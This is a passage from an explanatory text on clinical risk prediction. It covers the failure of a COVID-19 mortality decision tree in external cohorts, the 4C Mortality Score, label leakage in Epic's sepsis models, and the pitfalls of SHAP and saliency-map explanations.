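The AUROC of 0.77 for Delhi was calculated by averaging the model's sensitivity and specificity (the share of survivors it classes correctly), which gives the AUROC when a model has only two possible answers. Chatterjee and colleagues report two figures for the tree as "sensitivity" and "specificity", but these match their reported AUROCs only if they are the shares of predicted survivals and predicted deaths that were correct. The Dutch and French counts in the table are based on that interpretation.

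In all three external cohorts where researchers made the comparison, age alone ranked patients better than the tree, which ignores age. The difference could have been chance in France, but it was too large for that in the Netherlands. Even in the original Wuhan data, the tree's advantage over age could have been chance. Chatterjee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.87 for the tree and 0.83 for age alone in 344 of those patients.

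In Delhi, the tree identified 88% of the patients who died, and Makhija and colleagues called it a good predictor of mortality. They compared this figure with the 81% from Wuhan, but the 81% is the share of patients predicted to die who did die. In Delhi that share was 40%. The tree correctly classified only 65% of the survivors, with accuracy falling from 91% for mild cases to 74% for moderate cases and 33% for severe ones. It predicted death for 20 of the 30 people who recovered from severe COVID-19.

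This suggests that the tree mostly detects how ill someone is at the time of the blood test. That is useful on a ward with a wide mix of patients, but much less so in intensive care, where everyone is very ill and doctors need to know who will die. The tree did worst among the French intensive care patients.

Many patients lacked the tests the model needs to make a prediction. In the Delhi study, only 120 of the 841 patients had all of them. In London, 45% had an LDH result, and Gupta and colleagues estimated the missing results statistically, which adds uncertainty to their figure. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* (Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues, 2022) describes models that most of the Indian team built without LDH, because too few patients had a measurement.

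### Why it predicted too many deaths

The tree still correctly predicted about nine in ten deaths in the Dutch, French and Delhi cohorts. It failed because it also predicted death for many patients who survived, and these errors came largely from its first question.

In the Wuhan data, the median LDH of survivors was 251, and three quarters had levels below about 312, under the model's cut-off of 365. The median among Dutch survivors was 314, and a quarter had levels above 433. Among French survivors, the median was 389, so the model predicted death for more than half of them at its first question. Galanter and colleagues found the same problem in Chicago, where LDH averaged 386, compared with 274 in the Wuhan cohort.

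Part of the difference between hospitals may come from their LDH kits, because the two kinds in use give different numbers for the same blood. The normal range was 240–480 on the kit in Delhi and probably 135–250 on the one in Wuhan. Without a conversion, the tree would predict death for a healthy person in Delhi with an LDH of 400, from that value alone. The tree includes no instruction to convert, but Makhija and colleagues did so before using it. They also suspected that genetic differences between populations played a part. Galanter and colleagues thought ancestry was an unlikely explanation, because LDH had differed little between ethnic groups in a healthy population in Hawaii. They suggested that their patients may have come to hospital at a different stage of the illness.

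Readability did help here. Reeve and Twomey were able to point out the problem with the kits in 2020 because the paper stated the cut-off. The Chicago team could also trace the failure to a particular question in the tree, which would have been much harder with a neural network. But someone who had read the tree and knew about the kits would still have needed blood results from Chicago and Utrecht to work out how many survivors there had an LDH above 365.

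### The effect of case mix

A model can look worse in a hospital with a different case mix (the kinds of patients it treats and how ill they are), even if it works equally well for each kind of patient. Of the 351 patients used to build the tree, 159 (45%) died, compared with 12% of patients in the test set.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 in every hospital. In a hospital with 45% mortality, 450 of 1,000 patients die, and the model correctly predicts 405 of those deaths. It also wrongly predicts death for 55 of the 550 survivors, so 88% of its 460 predicted deaths are real. In a second hospital with 12% mortality, it correctly predicts 108 of 120 deaths and wrongly predicts death for 88 of the 880 survivors, so only 55% of its predicted deaths are real. Its AUROC is the same in both hospitals. A doctor in the second hospital should take a prediction of death much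 less seriously, but the tree's output doesn't show this because it is the same word in both places.

Lower mortality explains only part of the tree's fall in accuracy when it predicts death. By the same calculation, 69% of the imaginary model's predicted deaths would be correct in the Dutch cohort, where mortality was 20%, compared with 27% of the tree's. In Delhi, where mortality was 21%, the figures are 70% and 40%. The rest of the fall comes from the tree's poor specificity, which was 40% in the Netherlands and 18% in French intensive care.

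### A score that held up better

The 4C Mortality Score is also readable. Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, built it from 35,463 patients in 260 British hospitals, about a hundred times as many patients as Yan and colleagues had. They wanted a score that a doctor in protective equipment could add up at the bedside. Suppose Daniel is alert, takes 24 breaths a minute, and has an oxygen saturation of 94% and a urea of 6.

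| Item | Points | Daniel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 2 at 50–59, 4 at 60–69, 6 at 70–79, 7 from 80 | 4 |
| Sex | 1 if male | 1 |
| Other illnesses | 1 for one, 2 for more | 1 |
| Breaths per minute | 1 at 20–29, 2 from 30 | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation | 2 if below 92% | 0 |
| Consciousness | 2 if reduced | 0 |
| Urea (mmol/L) | 1 at 7–14, 3 above 14 | 0 |
| CRP (mg/L) | 1 at 50–99, 2 from 100 | 1 |
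| Total | up to 21 | 8 |

Knight and colleagues tested the score on 22,361 patients who entered the same study later. Of the 2,418 with 7 or 8 points, 13% died. So one readable model predicts that Daniel will die, while the other puts him in a group where 87% survived. Both use medically sensible inputs, and a reader cannot tell which one to believe just by reading them.

In those later patients the score had an AUROC of 0.77, and the average predicted risk matched the actual mortality of 30.1%. The AUROC was nearly the same for men and women and for the north and south of Britain, and it was higher in ethnic minorities (0.82 among South Asian patients and 0.83 among Black patients, for example). The readable score was almost as accurate as a machine-learning model with many more inputs, which had an AUROC of only 0.78.

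This was still a temporal validation in the same group of hospitals. For tests elsewhere, *External validation of risk scores to predict in-hospital mortality* (Hassan, Ramspek and colleagues, 2022) cites AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84 from several earlier studies and reports 0.85 in 1,028 patients from Lombardy and 0.87 in 432 from Leiden. The tree's AUROC was below 0.7 in four of its five outside cohorts, but those cohorts contained different patients, so the gap between the two models is only approximate.

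A careful reader in 2020 could have noticed two warning signs, the tree's small development sample and the absence of age. But another simple model from Wuhan, developed on about 300 patients, had an AUROC of 0.89 in Chicago, the highest of the eight published models that Galanter and colleagues tested. It used age, LDH and CRP, so it shared two of its three inputs with the tree. It combined them in a regression equation, where a somewhat high LDH raises the predicted risk gradually and cannot determine the prediction alone. That may be why it performed better despite Chicago's higher LDH values, but it is easy to find a plausible explanation once the results are known.

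The 4C score also failed in Leiden, where it overestimated risk at every level, by a margin that Hassan and colleagues judged unacceptably large. About 10% of the Leiden patients died, compared with 32% of those used to build the score. The Leiden patients were also younger, and many fell ill later in the pandemic, when treatment had improved. Adjusting the formula to local death rates largely solved the problem, but a hospital can do that only after it has collected data on its own patients' outcomes.

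The 4C score also performed poorly in intensive care. When researchers tested nine published models, including the 4C score, in another group of intensive care patients, the pooled AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.70. The tree's poor result in France is therefore weaker evidence against it than the Dutch and London results are.

The score is probably also less accurate at ranking patients over 70 by risk. Age contributes up to 7 of the 21 points, but everyone in their seventies gets 6 and everyone older gets 7, so age can separate these patients by only one point. The score did best in Lombardy and Leiden, where the median age was about 65. In the British validation, where 62% of patients were 70 or older, its AUROC was 0.77. *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* reports AUROCs of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.76 for the first three waves in Ontario, where the median age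 was 72. These cohorts differed in more than age, but Masvekar and colleagues saw a similar effect in 288 critically ill Italians with an average age of 75. A model based on age and sex had an AUROC of 0.57 in that group, only slightly better than chance.

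## The Epic sepsis model: sensible predictors that repeated what doctors already suspected

Epic Systems makes the health-record software used for about half of US patients, and it offers hospitals a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version, released in about 2017. Some of the model's most sensible predictors recorded what doctors had already decided to do, a different weakness from that of the COVID-19 tree, which failed largely because its cut-offs did not suit patients elsewhere.

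### An antibiotic order as a reason

The first version is a penalised logistic regression, the same kind of equation as Ruth's. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones, which reduces the risk of fitting noise. According to Aquino (2019), who reported on its use at Saint Louis University Hospital, Epic examined 350 data elements from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three sites. The inputs include temperature, heart rate, white blood cell counts, creatinine, other illnesses such as diabetes and heart failure, and various drugs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that these drugs include antibiotics.

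Clinicians saw little of how the model calculated a score. At Saint Louis, the model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and a high score triggered a pop-up warning of sepsis risk. The clinician could open a set of sepsis orders or choose another reply, such as that appropriate treatment was already in place. *Alert to Action* describes four risk categories at the Ochsner health system, with pop-ups only for the top two. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) adds that users could hover over the score to see which parameters the model used, and that hospitals could obtain details of its development. It does not mention any display of how much each parameter contributed to an individual patient's score.

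Suppose a patient, Elena, develops a fever and falling blood pressure at two in the afternoon. Her doctor suspects sepsis, sends blood for culture (a test for bacteria) and orders antibiotics. At a quarter past two, the model registers the order and her score rises from 4 to 7. This passes the hospital's threshold of 6 and triggers a pop-up. The doctor asks why and learns that the antibiotic order raised the score.

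The antibiotic order is a plausible explanation for the higher score, because people on antibiotics usually have an infection and sepsis starts with one. The explanation is also faithful, since the order did raise the score. But it is redundant for the doctor, who placed the order 15 minutes earlier.

A model can get a high AUROC from predictors that reflect what doctors already suspect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics early for 40 of these 50 and for 95 of the other 950. A model whose only input is whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics would then have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85. It would do as well at any other hospital where doctors were equally good at spotting infection, so it could pass an external validation. But before the doctors order antibiotics, every patient has the same score and the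 AUROC is 0.5. Even afterwards, the ten patients with sepsis whom the doctors missed still have the lowest score.

Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage. The label is the outcome a model is trained to predict, and it leaks when the inputs already contain someone's judgement that the outcome is present or developing.

### What the early tests found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and calibration was also poor.

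At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations. Sepsis developed in 843 of these (12%), and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843, so staff would have had to handle 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUROCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when the clinician intervened. Singh said Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". He thought this definition of sepsis was of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not think Epic had made an error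 in its analysis.

Epic disputed the study. According to TechTarget, a spokesperson said that the model would probably have found 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed", that the researchers had skipped the tuning required before deployment, and that their threshold flagged a large number of patients. The first point is fair, although it leaves out the other 6,788 alerts. The last is weaker, because their threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, and changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUROC.

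Bennett, Russell and colleagues had earlier reported better results for Epic's model in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019). They tested it on 8,206 hospitalisations in Colorado, and their co-authors included an Epic employee. The model's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early warning score that the hospitals were using. But they also took their sepsis cases from diagnosis codes, and the model typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

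### Scores from before the doctors acted

Sepsis has no obvious moment of onset, so researchers date it from when a patient's record first meets a set of criteria. Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria.

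They took each patient's highest score up to a given moment, and then moved that moment earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture was ordered | 0.53 | not reported | 6% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

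The figure of 0.87 for the whole stay includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis, when a warning is no use. On only the scores from before a blood culture, the model did little better than a coin toss. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that the team suspects some of the model's data encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

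Another possible reason for the decline is that the record contains less information early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before any sign of treatment, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison model's drop of 0.09 was more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15, even though it didn't use doctors' orders. Leakage probably accounts for much of the rest, but predicting sepsis that early is hard for any model.

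Taking each patient's highest score may also distort the results. The model produces a score every 20 minutes, so patients who stay longer have more chances of a high one. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours, or about 800 scores, compared with 86 hours and about 260 scores for patients without sepsis. If every score were an independent random number, the AUROC would be about 0.76. Before the criteria were met, the typical patient with sepsis had been in hospital for only five hours and had about 15 scores, so with random numbers the patient without sepsis would nearly always have the higher maximum. A patient's real scores are similar to each other, so the actual distortion is much smaller. Still, 0.87 is probably too high, and some of the later figures may be too low. The comparison model is better evidence of leakage, because Kamran and colleagues evaluated it in the same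 way.

The list of inputs did help people see the problem. In September 2021, more than two years before the timing study came out, the medical news site Stat ran an article whose headline suggested that the model's variables might explain its failures. But nobody could tell from the list how much of the AUROC depended on those variables. Finding out required a validation that accounted for when each score had appeared. An ordinary external validation over the whole stay would have made the model look excellent.

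A redundant alert can still be useful if it speeds up care. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, reports that in a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, the model's alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, and a pharmacist may learn from an alert what the doctor already suspects. Kamran and colleagues cite a different study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics. The trial is better evidence of patient benefit than any AUROC, but it tested the alerts together with one department's response to them.

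### Worse where patients were sicker

The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a test on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other signs and symptoms of very sick patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

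Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the separate results for each hospital from the researchers and report them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 in the two with the lowest rates, 4% and 5%. The hospitals with rates in between fit the pattern less neatly.

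Giving an illness a weight in the Epic sepsis model only shifts the scores of everyone who has that illness. It does not help the model pick out which of two patients with heart failure is developing sepsis. Someone reading the model could easily have expected it to allow for comorbidity, because its inputs include diabetes, heart failure and other illnesses.

The nine-hospital study compared hospitals rather than groups of patients, so it was not a stratified validation. Hospitals with many cancer patients also tend to have more comorbidity and more sepsis, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of the three. A study that tested whether the model works less well for patients with several illnesses would have to compare the model's performance in those patients with its performance in healthier patients at the same hospital.

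Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with the two from Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. But almost none of the variation between sites was due to chance, so a hospital could not assume that it would get anything close to 0.65. The two Michigan studies also covered overlapping periods at the same medical centre, so many of the same patients probably count twice. The pool excludes the Colorado result of 0.73 and one of 0.83 from another hospital, both of which relied on diagnosis codes recorded for billing. These codes seem to favour the model, perhaps because its developers used them too.

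The pool also leaves out a test in a poorer population. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, followed 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston, where most patients were Hispanic or Black and many had low incomes. The alert caught 15% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window, and 8% of alerts were correct over that period. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Ostermayer and colleagues think differences from the population Epic used probably contributed to the poor results, but they had no richer patients for comparison, so deprivation may have contributed little.

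### A less readable successor

Epic's second version, released in 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. One of these trees can be as easy to follow as the COVID-19 tree, but nobody can follow the sum of many of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model uses 66 features, which Epic derived from 900 candidate variables. The model's score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability.

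*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that flagged 60% of sepsis cases in advance.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUROC before doctors acted | Score that flags 60% of cases | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
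| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The old version ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version outperformed it at every site and threshold. The new version's performance also dropped little when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The new version, which nobody could interpret, was therefore more accurate and depended less on what doctors already suspected.

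The new model was less readable, but that may not be why it was better. Epic had changed both the algorithm and the definition of sepsis, and all four health systems had tuned the new model on their own past patients, whereas the old one had fixed weights. A regression with the same definition and tuning might have closed some of the gap, but Wong and colleagues did not test one.

Because the model was tuned at each of the four health systems, the study is closer to four temporal validations, each of a local version on later patients, than to a test of one fixed model. It gives a hospital that plans to tune the model some idea of what to expect. But the hospital could not use a threshold from elsewhere without testing it, because the score needed to flag 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan had used Emory's 37, it would have flagged fewer than 60% of its cases.

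At the 60% level, Michigan had nearly seven false alarms for each true one and Oregon had three. The AUROC does not reflect how many alarms were false because sepsis was rare. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but four in five of its flagged encounters did not involve sepsis.

The figures also depend on which patients a study counts. Wong and colleagues included everyone seen in the emergency department. Many of these patients went home within hours and are fairly easy to rank below patients with sepsis. The study also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model has no reliable score for them. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

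The outcome also still depended on doctors' judgement. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If every doctor missed a case, the patient would count as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. Because the alerts were live, they could also have prompted the orders that made the prediction correct. Wong and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, since the rate of sepsis stayed the same after the switch and the old version had already been issuing alerts.

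Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version of the Epic sepsis model on local data and ran it, with its alerts hidden, on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, it was 0.89 and did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before antibiotics or cultures. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The model may still rely partly on doctors' behaviour, and its inputs still include the drugs that a patient has received. But another measure, which rewards correct alerts, improved in the lactate analysis. This suggests that the patients counted were a higher-risk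 group, who are harder to rank.

Even the AUROC of 0.89 is high largely because many cases were easy. In two thirds of the encounters, the emergency department sent the patient home. Among the patients it admitted, the AUROC was 0.75.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the fixed model, with no local tuning, at three hospitals around Boston. Using each patient's highest score, as is usual, they found an AUROC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospitalisations, so the improvement over version 1 does not seem to depend entirely on tuning. They then tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor facing an alert wants to know. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues got better results for single predictions from the tuned versions, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, but at most 5% of those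 alerts were correct.

None of these studies of version 2 measured whether patients did better. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

Wong and colleagues also checked the new version for fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Differences in AUROC between groups mostly matched differences in how common sepsis was, and they saw no sign that the model performed unusually well or badly for any group given its sepsis rate. They did not report results by deprivation or comorbidity. The AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital that treats many patients who cannot pay, but that figure covers all its patients together. The missing comorbidity results are harder to understand, because the nine-hospital study had already linked comorbidity to poor performance. The new model's two lowest AUROCs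 also came from Michigan and Oregon, the two sites made up entirely of referral centres for complex cases.

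## Feature attributions that look right whether or not the model is

A clinician who wants reasons for a score from Epic's second sepsis model needs a post hoc explanation, usually a feature attribution, which is a set of numbers showing how much each input (or "feature") raised or lowered one prediction. A model that will fail at the next hospital can have attributions just as sensible as those of a model that will work there, so seeing the largest numbers on inputs with a known link to the disease is not a good reason to trust a model more.

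### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the winnings. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in that average when i is also known. The fraction weights each set S by the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random ordering of all the inputs.

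Two inputs can be added in only two orders, so each input's contribution is the average of two changes. The cardiologist's patient in the earlier example has heart failure and normal creatinine. The network adds 1.4 to the log-odds only when heart failure and raised creatinine occur together. Each occurs in half of patients, independently of the other.

- With nothing known about him, the average addition is 0.35, because a quarter of patients have both conditions.
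- With only his heart failure known, it is 0.7.
- With only his normal creatinine known, it is 0.
- With both known, it is 0.

Heart failure therefore gets ½(0.7 − 0.35) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.175, and normal creatinine gets ½(0 − 0.35) + ½(0 − 0.7) = −0.525. The two sum to −0.35, the gap between his output and the average. So this chart too shows heart failure raising his risk, although the network added nothing for it. The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.175 reflects how heart failure would raise his expected output if nobody had measured his creatinine. A cardiologist could easily misread it as heart failure's effect on his score.

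Readers can also make the opposite mistake. For a linear equation with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. If the average surgical patient were 72, like Ruth, her age would have a SHAP value of zero, even though the equation adds 1.1 for it.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with three properties. The contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input contributes nothing, and an input's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more. These properties concern only how a prediction is divided among the inputs, so explanations of a badly calibrated model have them too.

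LIME produces a similar-looking chart using a different method. It creates many versions of the patient's data with some inputs altered, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings for these weights do not produce Shapley values, so its contributions can lack one or more of the three properties.

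For images, the explanation is usually a heat map that colours the regions with the most influence on the output. A common method, Grad-CAM, calculates this influence from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the network's internal signals changed slightly. Researchers often judge the heat map by eye. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies and listed the evaluation of the explanations as only qualitative in 27 of them.

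### Two blood tests that always agree

SHAP needs a rule for handling the unknown inputs when it calculates v(S). The conditional version averages over patients who share the known values. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs from patients picked at random, even if the resulting combination makes no sense. The two versions agree when inputs are independent, as in the heart failure example, but medical inputs rarely are.

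*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a model with two inputs that always agree to show how much this matters. In a clinical version with invented numbers, a hospital measures creatinine and cystatin C, another blood marker of kidney function. In its development data, both are raised in half of patients and neither is raised in the rest. Among patients with raised results, 20% die, compared with 4% of the others. One developer builds a model using only creatinine, and another uses only cystatin C. The two models predict the same risk for each patient, either 20% or 4%. Both have an AUROC of 0.69 and perfect calibration.

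For a patient with both markers raised, the prediction is 20% and the average is 12%, so SHAP has eight percentage points to divide.

| Model | Version of SHAP | Creatinine | Cystatin C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only creatinine | Interventional | +8 | 0 |
| Uses only cystatin C | Interventional | 0 | +8 |
| Uses only creatinine | Conditional | +4 | +4 |
| Uses only cystatin C | Conditional | +4 | +4 |

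The conditional version gives credit to the test that each model never uses. In the creatinine model, learning that cystatin C is raised means that creatinine must be raised too, so the expected prediction rises by 8 percentage points, from 12% to 20%. If creatinine is already known, cystatin C adds nothing. Cystatin C's attribution is the average of these two effects, 4 points. The interventional version correctly gives the unused test zero. But a kidney specialist would find all four charts reasonable, since both tests measure kidney function.

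Now a hospital with many frail patients starts using both models. Creatinine comes from muscle, so people with little muscle can have a normal level despite failing kidneys.

| Test results | Patients | Deaths | Expected by creatinine model | Expected by cystatin C model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both raised | 400 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Neither raised | 400 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Only cystatin C raised | 200 | 40 | 8 | 40 |
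| Total | 1,000 | 136 | 104 | 136 |

The creatinine model has an O/E ratio of 1.31 and an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 1 and 0.66 for the cystatin C model. The result might be reversed at a third hospital. Steroids can raise cystatin C without harming the kidneys, so if the 200 patients with conflicting results there were on steroids and only eight died, the creatinine model would be the accurate one. No chart from the first hospital could show which model to use, because that depends on why the tests disagree in the new patients.

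Outcome data may also fail to reveal that the models differ. If the tests agreed at the second hospital too, both models would pass. The interventional chart would still help because, unlike the conditional chart, it shows when a model relies on creatinine alone. Someone who knows this can look for patients whose creatinine is misleading.

Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional version is the right one. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation, so on this view their approximation was better than their definition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts an objection from Aas, Jullum and Løland that the interventional version runs the model on cases that never occur. In the first hospital, no patient had raised cystatin C and normal creatinine, so a complex model's output for such a patient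 would be a guess. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions.

The effect also appears in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) built a linear model of five-year mortality from a US health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so the interventional version gave it no credit, but the conditional version gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model did use.

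Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" and suit someone studying how a particular model behaves. Conditional values, which are "true to the data", suit, for example, a biologist searching for genes that affect a drug's success, who doesn't care which of several equally good models found them. The SHAP software offers both versions, and its documentation makes the same distinction, so a reader who sees "SHAP" under a chart needs to know which version produced it. Even a value of zero means different things in the two versions, as *Null importance* (2026) points out.

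### Checking explanations against the medical literature

*Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (Le and Ton, 2025) treats agreement between SHAP and published research as evidence that a model is trustworthy. Le and Ton trained neural networks to predict 13 chronic diseases from 38 answers to a US telephone survey, with complete data on 154,475 people. For each disease, they used SHAP to find the three most influential inputs and searched the literature for a link between each input and the disease. They found one for all 39, and concluded that the approach "can be broadly trusted for chronic disease prediction".

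The check would have caught some kinds of failure. A top input for stroke with no conceivable connection to health, for example, would have been a reason to suspect the model or the data. But Le and Ton had already restricted the inputs to factors such as weight, smoking, exercise, education and access to a doctor. Researchers have linked most of these to most chronic diseases, so three inputs picked at random might also have passed. Le and Ton did not test this.

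They also adjusted the rankings before checking them. They left out general health, physical health and days of poor health because they considered these more likely to be consequences of disease than causes. Employment ranked in the top three for 11 of the 13 diseases, and they reinterpreted it as a sign of age, which was not one of the inputs. Retired people did have much more disease than students. But respondents could also answer "unable to work", which may be because they were already ill. Le and Ton acknowledge this but then analyse employment only as a marker of age.

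The survey records diseases that people already have, so some inputs may be effects of the disease. For stroke, the third most influential input was difficulty walking. Le and Ton matched it to research showing that physical activity prevents strokes, but strokes can also cause difficulty walking. A model that recognises stroke survivors by this difficulty would produce the same SHAP ranking, but it would be of little use to someone who wants to avoid a first stroke. Similarly, the first Epic model's inputs included doctors' responses to the sepsis it was supposed to predict.

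The rankings also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. Education was influential for both groups of cancers. Le and Ton cite evidence that the risk of non-melanoma skin cancer rises with socioeconomic development and, for the other cancers, that lower socioeconomic status raises the risk of colorectal cancer. Whichever direction the model learned for education could therefore count as agreement with the evidence.

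The check did not separate the better models from the worse ones. All 13 passed, although accuracy ranged from 62% for high cholesterol to 78% for stroke, and the asthma model missed nearly half of the people with asthma. The accuracy figures come from held-out people in the same survey, and they are slightly optimistic because Le and Ton also used those people to choose the best version of each model. They did no external validation and did not report calibration. The models output relative scores, not probabilities, so a user with a score of 0.6 cannot tell how likely the disease is.

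So the inference supports only the claim that the models picked up associations other researchers have also found. It cannot show that the predicted risks are accurate, that the associations will hold elsewhere, or that an input came before the disease. Both kidney models would have passed the same check. Le and Ton concede in their limitations that agreement with the literature "doesn't guarantee trustworthiness", and give the example of heart disease in women, which doctors have under-recognised partly because they expect it in men. A model that learned the same pattern would match the literature and repeat the mistake.

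### Does the attribution describe the model?

All this assumes that the attribution is faithful to the model. Researchers can test whether it is without patient outcomes, by changing the model and checking whether the explanation changes too.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two such tests for heat maps. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so a heat map that describes that learning should look very different afterward. The other compares the trained network's maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels, which have no real relationship to the inputs. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to the model and its training data. Guided Backpropagation acted more like an edge detector.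 On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs and the outline of the lungs, which might look like medical knowledge.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified that result by showing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The tests can still expose a method that ignores the model, but passing them does not prove that a map is correct, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with.

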